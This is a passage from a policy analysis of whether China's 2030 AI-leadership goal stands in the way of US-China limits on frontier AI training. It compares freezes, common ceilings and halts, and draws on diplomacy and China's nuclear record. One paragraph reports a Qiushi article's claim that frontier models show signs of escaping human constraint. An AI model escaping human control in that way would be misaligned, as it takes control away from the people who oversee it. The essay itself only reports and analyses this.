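How fast the follower catches up depends on its supply of chips and the size of the starting gap. If export controls held the growth of its computation to 25% a year, it would need about ten years to reach the ceiling, and for most of that time the agreement would feel much like a freeze. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computation of its Chinese counterpart, well below the national ratio. A Chinese lab that started that far behind and doubled its computation every year would catch up in under two years.

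The example also leaves out existing models. Under the low ceiling, the leader would still own the model it had trained with 100 units, and the follower couldn't train one to match it. Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models, partly because nobody can take back weights that a company has published. They say their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That is true of new training, but American companies would keep the best existing models for as long as the halt lasted, perhaps for decades. A low ceiling would therefore partly freeze the American lead in place. China could probably accept this if the halt began when its best models were about three months behind, as they were in December 2026. It would look much worse if the gap had first grown to a year.

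The draft treaty would compensate China in one way. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council, and each could veto changes to the limits. Chinese officials could reasonably present this as recognition that China is one of the world's two leading AI powers.

Some versions of pacing would be worse for China than a freeze. Parrack suggests that the United States could limit its spending on AI research to twice China's and put the rest into safety and security, while still widening its lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Chinese commentators see the American debate in much the same way. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an industry analyst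 who thinks American companies want everyone else to slow down because staying ahead is getting harder.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 offers some support for this. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for limits that force countries to scrap weapons they already have. The treaty also fixed a ranking, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

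The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes the deal that would come closest to suiting the 2030 goal. Its "Plan A" would ban rapid self-improvement by AI, make the work of frontier training centres public, and let companies in several countries reach comparable capability, according to the summary in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chinese labs would gain access to American methods, and China could share the lead without overtaking anyone. Beijing would find the enforcement less welcome, because if the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the computing power added since it began, in one version by using kill switches that each held over the other's chips.

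China could also benefit from an American slowdown without signing an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that a pause would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Even if they are right, the gap would be more likely to shrink than to grow.

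### Does the goal cover superintelligence at all?

An official could argue that a halt to superintelligence falls outside the 2030 goal because the people who set the goal didn't expect human-like AI until about twenty years after that date. Li Meng presented the plan in 2017 as a programme for data-driven AI and mentioned an expectation that human-like AI would arrive only around 2050.

This reading of the document is sound, but what counts as "world-leading" changes as the field advances, so China could hardly claim to lead in 2030 if only American companies had superintelligence. A halt that bound both countries would remove this problem, because China wouldn't need superintelligence to lead if nobody were allowed to build it. The argument therefore holds only if China trusts the United States to keep the halt and doesn't suspect American labs of evading it.

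A sceptic could reply that Chinese leaders would now read the plan as covering superintelligence. Its third step has China "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", and in 2026 the highest of those would arguably be AI that outperforms people at everything. The latest five-year plan also calls for researchers to explore paths to general AI. An official who opposed a halt could easily cite either plan.

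The phrase "commanding heights" is a weak basis for refusing a mutual halt. Holding the commanding heights means that no rival is ahead, and a mutual halt would bar both sides from the same advances. Since October 2025 the leadership has also used the phrase mainly about applying AI in industry. In the 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to occupy the technological heights and, in the same sentence, to keep applications secure and controllable, an instruction that a supporter of a halt could quote.

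Chinese companies' goals may matter more than either argument. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies have begun to take human-level general AI seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, a narrow halt would block little that they currently want, while the broad halt that Scher and colleagues prefer would stop the self-training systems that the companies openly discuss.

### Would it matter if the limit came after 2030?

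A freeze agreed in 2027 would openly contradict the goal, because the leadership would be accepting second place three years before its deadline for leading. The same freeze in 2031 would break no pending promise, since officials would have declared the goal met or let it lapse by then. Beijing would still dislike it almost as much, because it would keep China behind the United States.

The date has the opposite effect under a common ceiling. In the invented example, the follower catches up about three years and four months after the agreement starts. If the ceiling took effect at the beginning of 2027, the follower would catch up in spring 2030, just in time for the goal, but a ceiling that started in 2031 would delay this until 2034. An official who really wanted to meet the 2030 deadline would therefore have some reason to seek an early ceiling at the American level.

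The date when China can make enough good chips probably matters more than 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which the country accepts weaker computing power and somewhat weaker models for about ten years while it catches up in chip production, relying on its strength in applications in the meantime. Since the essay dates from November 2025, the strategy would run to about 2035. A freeze in 2027 or 2031 would come before China had closed the gap. A freeze in 2036 might preserve equality, or even a Chinese lead, so Beijing could be more willing to accept one then.

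Waiting would also make any limit harsher. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which comes to a factor of 81 from 2027 to 2031. To hold AI at the same capability, negotiators would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations to roughly 10²², the level at which the draft treaty only begins to require approval. Countries would also have more chips to track by then, and perhaps secret data centres to find. In the AI 2040 scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, so an agreement in 2031 would come too late.

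Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments also have to control who may run it and for what. In 2027 a treaty could leave existing models alone and still achieve most of its purpose. By 2031, if AI Plus goes to plan, Chinese factories, hospitals and government offices will depend on AI agents, some of which may run on the models a treaty would restrict. A treaty would then no longer conflict with the 2030 goal, but it would interfere much more than a 2027 treaty with AI adoption, which Beijing has since put in that goal's place.

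## How much does the goal weigh in Beijing's position on AI limits?

The 2030 goal seems to weigh little in Beijing's position on AI limits. Chinese leaders did not invoke it in their main statements on AI cooperation in 2026, and China has refused nuclear limits for years without a comparable goal for nuclear weapons. The evidence is thin, though, because Washington does not appear to have offered Beijing a limit on frontier AI to accept or refuse. The goal may be a bigger obstacle in the United States, where officials have long cited it as a sign that China will not stop.

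### What has China agreed to?

China has signed very little on AI safety, and much of its supposed agreement with the United States comes from one government's account of a conversation.

| Date | Subject | Source of the wording | Restriction announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries | One military use |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | A Chinese proposal | None |
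| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | A signed agreement | None |
| September 2026 | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Separate American and Chinese lists | None |
| November 2026 | AI to stay under human control | China's account of Xi's remarks | None in particular |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's account | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | The US treasury secretary's account | Military uses, undefined |

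The nuclear understanding is the clearest restriction. Xi and Biden reached it in Lima, and both governments included it in their published summaries, so the evidence for it doesn't come from one side alone. But nobody signed a treaty or explained how to check compliance, and China gave up little, since there is no sign that it planned to let software launch its missiles. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a broader blueprint on military AI, and China declined to. The blueprint wasn't legally binding either, so Beijing was apparently wary of even a nonbinding promise about military AI in general.

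Premier Li Qiang presented the Action Plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern computing power, data, open-source software and help for developing countries. The safety section calls for risk assessment, testing, controls matched to the level of risk, and shared information about threats. It proposes no ceiling on training and no halt, so a Chinese lab could follow the whole plan and still train the largest model it could afford.

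Li also proposed a world organisation for AI, which was founded in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, that formed AI partnerships with China at that year's conference. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that Xi called the organisation a major move to answer the Global South's call. He also promised regional centres for applying AI, in partnership with the African Union, the Arab League and four other groups. The founding agreement is the only signed text in the table, and the ministry describes the body as a way to promote AI development and governance. Beijing is evidently willing to sign agreements that increase its influence, but that is little evidence of whether it would sign one that held back its companies.

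### The talks with Washington

The dialogue with the United States began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers", a rank Beijing can claim without waiting for 2030. Officials had held a first session by the time of Xi's return visit in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

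Each government published its own list of results from that visit. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. The two sides were to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American version matches this in substance but uses a different name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The term does not appear in the Chinese list, and *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026) reports that Beijing said only that it "respects" the change. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in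 general, and there is no evidence that the two governments have begun negotiating over superintelligence. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The accounts diverged much more after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives AI one sentence, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as quoted by jacquesthibs. The account of the understanding on military decisions comes from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who described it to CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should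 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Neither the guardrails nor the military understanding appears in China's account. Such summaries leave a lot out, so the omission isn't a denial. But Chinese officials published the nuclear understanding in 2024, and they could have done the same here if they had wanted to be held to it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. For now, it is safer to treat the military understanding as something an American official said about Xi.

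Trump was also the one publicly resisting rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported in September that Xi had urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described much the same split in November. Xi risked little by sounding keen, because a leader who expects the other side to refuse can call for cooperation without having to give anything up.

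### A warning in the Party's theory journal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even pose grave risks to human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet.

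The Party's press had already covered superintelligence in January, when the *People's Daily* published a conversation about it with Zeng Yi, who studies AI safety at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But officials look to *Qiushi* for the correct line on a question. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, eight days after the leaders met, so its editors probably did not regret the wording.

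The remedies are much milder than the warning. The *Qiushi* author wants governments to develop and share tools for detecting risks, draw safety "red lines", and keep AI under human control. The author also wants each country to choose its own way of regulating and to give industry reasonable room for experiments. Since a full agreement is unlikely soon, the author says, countries should build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

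The author never calls for slowing down AI development. A treaty on weather warnings would do nothing about models that escape human control, so anyone who took the warning about human survival at face value should want faster action than this. The text is consistent with at least two explanations for the mismatch. The passage on human survival may be one paragraph in a long list of dangers, with no policy behind it yet. Or the leadership may be worried but see no partner for anything more ambitious while Trump rejects global regulation.

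The author blames the stall in cooperation on certain countries (plainly the United States) that have imposed repeated export controls, treated AI as a security matter and formed small clubs outside the United Nations. In the author's account, this has destroyed trust between the major powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Chinese ambitions play no part in this explanation. A Party journal is unlikely to blame Beijing, but its choice of complaint is still informative, since it is about restrictions on chips and groups formed outside the UN.

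### The planned AI law

China's legislation, like its diplomacy, focuses on controlling AI products rather than limiting how capable they become. China has no comprehensive AI law yet. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks. In November the planning commission promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) on the news site ifeng.

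These rules would make some international limits easier for Beijing to accept than others. Officials already decide whether a chatbot may reach the public, so compulsory testing before release would add tests to an existing process. A limit on training would require a system for tracking computation, which Chinese regulators have not had to build. It would also be new to Chinese companies, which are used to officials restricting what a model may say but not how large it may be.

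### Do Chinese officials cite the 2030 goal?

Chinese officials don't mention the 2030 goal in four of the most relevant texts of 2026: the foreign ministry's account of Xi's July speech, the list of September outcomes, China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, and the *Qiushi* essay. If the goal were a serious obstacle, one might expect them to mention it when they discuss limits. They also don't use the vaguer aim of leading the world as a reason to avoid restrictions. The closest thing to a reason is Xi's objection, in July, to countries that overstretch national security and place their own security above that of others.

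Chinese commentators can also discuss the competition without relying on the goal. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026) ("From technological change to global governance") describes major countries as competing for the commanding heights of future development. Zhou measures the contest by model rankings, open weights and access to electricity. He is pleased that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one set of tests, but doesn't judge that result against the 2017 plan.

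The absence of the 2030 goal from all four texts is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Three of the texts are for foreigners, and a diplomat who wanted to protect the goal would have good reason not to mention it. Some invented percentages illustrate this. If the goal did matter, each text for foreigners might have a 10% chance of mentioning it, and the *Qiushi* essay, which officials read, a 30% chance. The chance that none of the four would mention it is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 51%. If the goal didn't matter, its absence from all four would be almost certain. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the goal matters should therefore lower it to about 34%. This calculation treats the texts as independent, but officials copy approved wording from one to the next, so the absence is even weaker evidence than it suggests.

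Internal papers on what Beijing should accept in the dialogue would be better evidence. Officials arguing among themselves would have no reason to hide the goal, so if they never mentioned it, that would be strong evidence that it carries little weight in Beijing's position.

### What else could make Beijing reluctant?

Other explanations for China's reluctance to accept AI limits are at least as plausible as the 2030 goal. The explanations are hard to tell apart today because, under most of them, China would talk about safety and sign no limits. Beijing would respond differently to a real proposal depending on which explanation was correct.

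| Main reason for reluctance | What Beijing would do that the other reasons don't predict |
|---|---|
| The 2030 goal | Resist until 2030 and then relax, or relax sooner if it declared the goal met |
| Chip controls as containment | Demand relief from the controls in return for any limit, whatever its form |
| Fear of being locked in behind | Refuse a freeze but consider an equal ceiling, and soften as the gap closed |
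| Distrust of inspection | Accept a strict limit that others could check from outside, but refuse a mild one that needed inspectors on site |
| Economic need | Accept a cap on the largest training runs but fight limits on everyday use |
| Military use | Accept civilian limits but exempt the armed forces |
| Doubt about the danger | Change its mind quickly after a serious accident |

Chinese officials talk most about chip controls. The *Qiushi* author blames them for the lack of trust, and Chinese commentators expected Washington to use the September summit to tighten its hold on Chinese AI, according to Asia Times. They thought more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing sees every American proposal as an attempt at containment, it will distrust even a fair one. But the controls have not stopped it from talking. Washington was tightening restrictions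 on Chinese companies around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, as Udinmwen notes, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI safety. Chinese complaints about chips may also be partly a bargaining position, because Beijing would want relief from the controls whatever it thinks about limits on AI.

The explanation easiest to confuse with the goal is the fear of being locked in behind, because both would make Beijing reject a freeze at present levels. But only the fear would outlast 2030. If the goal were the problem, negotiators might solve it with wording that recognised China as a leading AI power. That wording would do nothing for a government worried about actually being behind.

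**Distrust of inspection** is almost impossible to assess so far. Nothing China has accepted on AI requires an inspector, but none of it sets a numerical limit either, so there has been nothing to inspect. *Qiushi*'s emphasis on each country's right to choose its own regulation does suggest that China would not welcome foreign officials in its data centres.

**Economic need** would make Beijing more willing to accept some types of limit than others. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews, Sheehan says Xi thinks AI can improve a huge number of industries. Existing models can provide much of that benefit, so a cap on the largest training runs should then be one of the easier limits for Beijing to accept, and a cap on the number of AI agents at work one of the hardest.

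The evidence for **military use** is better than for most of the others. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in *Qiushi* that AI's role in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, from finding targets to supporting decisions, showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare, according to Trivium China (2026). At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2018, China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons but not on their development. Its definition covered only weapons that learned by themselves and that nobody could switch off, which would exclude nearly every real weapon. China's refusal of the Seoul blueprint and its silence about Bessent's military understanding fit the same pattern. The exception is the nuclear understanding, which covers the one decision that no leader wants to delegate anyway.

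Chinese leaders may also **doubt the danger**. Sheehan argues that Americans tend to interpret every AI accident or breakthrough as a sign of whether general AI is close, while China's political leaders look at new evidence without that question in mind. Martin Chorzempa, in the same collection, says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety work. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagines Xi answering a request to slow down by telling Trump to deal with his own AI if it worries him. That is a columnist's guess, but it is a sensible answer for a country that is behind. The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence that this doubt is weakening.

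Beijing probably has more than one of these reasons, and different parts of the government may care about different ones. The army has no obvious interest in the revenue of AI companies, for example, and the planning commission doesn't run weapons programmes. The goal differs from the other reasons in that its influence can only be tested properly by what happens after 2030, which is another four years away.

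### What China did about nuclear weapons

China's record on nuclear arms control helps test how much the 2030 goal matters, because Beijing never announced a target date for leading the world in nuclear weapons. If China behaved there much as people expect it to behave over AI, a dated goal isn't needed to explain that behaviour.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. It had kept testing during the negotiations, although the United States and Russia had stopped, and it carried out its last announced test that July. By then China had tested 45 times and the United States more than 1,000. The treaty applied the same rule to everyone but left the Americans with far more data for designing warheads. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and Washington has since questioned whether China has fully kept to the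 ban.

Beijing was therefore willing to sign a limit that preserved a rival's advantage, once it had finished the tests it most wanted. The AI equivalent would be for China to train a model it considered good enough and then support a common halt. American negotiators should perhaps expect a burst of Chinese training just before any such agreement takes effect.

From 2019, the Trump administration pressed Beijing to join talks with Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals, and Beijing refused. The United States then had about 5,800 warheads, including retired ones, and China had about 300. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join if the Americans came down to its level. The foreign ministry was still refusing in August 2025, when it called three-way disarmament talks neither reasonable nor realistic. By then, outside experts put China's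 arsenal at around 600 warheads, twice its earlier size but still much smaller than the American or Russian arsenal.

These nuclear decisions fit a fear of being locked into an inferior position fairly well. China accepted a testing rule that applied equally to all, and rejected talks that it expected to lock in or exploit its numerical disadvantage. It had no nuclear equivalent of the 2030 goal when it made these choices. If Beijing one day refuses a freeze on AI, the nuclear record suggests that it would probably have refused even without the 2017 plan.

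China's record gives less support to a simple version of the inspection argument. During the test-ban negotiations, China tried to make inspections harder to start, and the treaty requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve each one. But China also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which brings foreign inspectors into chemical plants. It seems to dislike inspections without ruling them out, and to mind them less when many countries face the same ones.

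In July 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan rather than inspections or its smaller arsenal. Beijing was using the talks as leverage in another dispute, and it could do the same with the AI dialogue. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he both raised Taiwan and asked for coordination on AI.

The comparison has limits. China accepted the test ban under a different leadership, which wanted better relations with the West. AI also earns money, unlike nuclear weapons. And China is much closer to the United States in AI than it was in warheads. Beijing may find a gap of a few months between the best models easier to accept than a 19-to-one ratio in warheads, though the gap in computing power is still large.

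### How Americans use the 2017 goal

American officials have quoted the 2030 goal since 2017, often in a stronger form than the Chinese text supports. In November of that year Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, spoke about the plan at a conference in Washington. He said the Chinese government had declared that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025, and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The State Council had promised a lead in only some technologies by 2025 and had not mentioned the United States.

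Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. Its 2021 final report cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade as a reason for the United States to spend much more and move faster. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 annual threat assessment goes further, describing a Chinese strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030". The date matches the 2017 plan, but displacing the United States is the agencies' interpretation.

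The intelligence agencies may have secret evidence for their judgment, and they would be right not to rely only on what Beijing publishes. But many people who repeat the 2030 date have no such evidence. Senior Chinese officials had largely stopped mentioning the goal by 2025, so it was probably better known in Washington than in most Chinese ministries.

The goal matters for limits because of an argument that Thompson often hears from people in AI safety. They say America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too. They conclude that America can't slow down because China won't. This conclusion depends on the claim that China won't slow down, and China's published promise to lead by 2030 looks like strong support for that claim. Thompson found that many people in the AI industry who argue this way begin by admitting that they are not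 experts on China.

This belief could block a deal even if Beijing felt free to sign. Suppose the United States would gain 10 from a limit that China kept and lose 30 from one that China secretly broke. Signing is then worthwhile for the United States only if the chance that China complies is above 75%.

| Chance that China complies | Loss if it cheats | Expected value of signing for the US |
|---|---|---|
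| 80% | 30 | +2 |
| 60% | 30 | −6 |
| 60% | 10 | +2 |

An American president who thought the chance was 80% would sign. If his advisers convinced him that the 2017 plan was a vow to win no matter what, he might lower his estimate to 60% and refuse, although nothing in China had changed. The last row shows what happens if inspectors can catch cheating early, so that the United States loses only 10 from it. The deal is then worth signing even at 60%. Good inspections would therefore make it much less important how Washington interprets the plan, but they would be hard to negotiate if Beijing's real objection is to being inspected.

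### Is the race overstated?

Some China specialists think Americans exaggerate both the race and the consequences of losing it. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if they slowed down together but neither wants to do so alone. He doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". By his account, Bessent has said that a China with superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan says specialists in nuclear security find this very hard to believe. If they are right, Chinese cheating would do less harm than Washington fears, and a deal would require less trust.

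Others argue that China and the United States are pursuing different goals in AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans expect software to improve itself very fast. She points out that China's vision suits the factories it already has, and America's suits its chips.

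Over the past year or two, it has become difficult to maintain that no one in China is racing to build general AI. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is devoted to building it, and Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on systems that could manage their own improvement. Chorzempa says Liang is an outlier in how seriously he takes these ambitions, but DeepSeek and Moonshot both name general AI as their aim.

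Liang's ambition weakens the researchers' point about the race more than their point about the 2017 goal. His ambition doesn't come from the State Council's plan, which appeared six years before his company existed, and he would presumably keep it if the State Council withdrew the plan. Americans who want to show that China will not slow down would make a stronger case by quoting him than by citing the plan.

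Chinese commentators make a similar mistake about Washington. According to Asia Times, many of them thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If each side sees the other's interest in safety as a tactic, neither earns much goodwill by raising the subject.

Beijing could try to correct the American reading of its 2017 goal by announcing that the targets in AI Plus have replaced those of 2017. This would be easy to do, and it would take away a line that American hawks find useful to quote. But Washington has already seen Beijing drop the name Made in China 2025 while keeping the policy, so it would have good reason to discount the announcement. Letting inspectors see how Chinese companies use their largest computing clusters would persuade far more people, though it would be a much larger concession.
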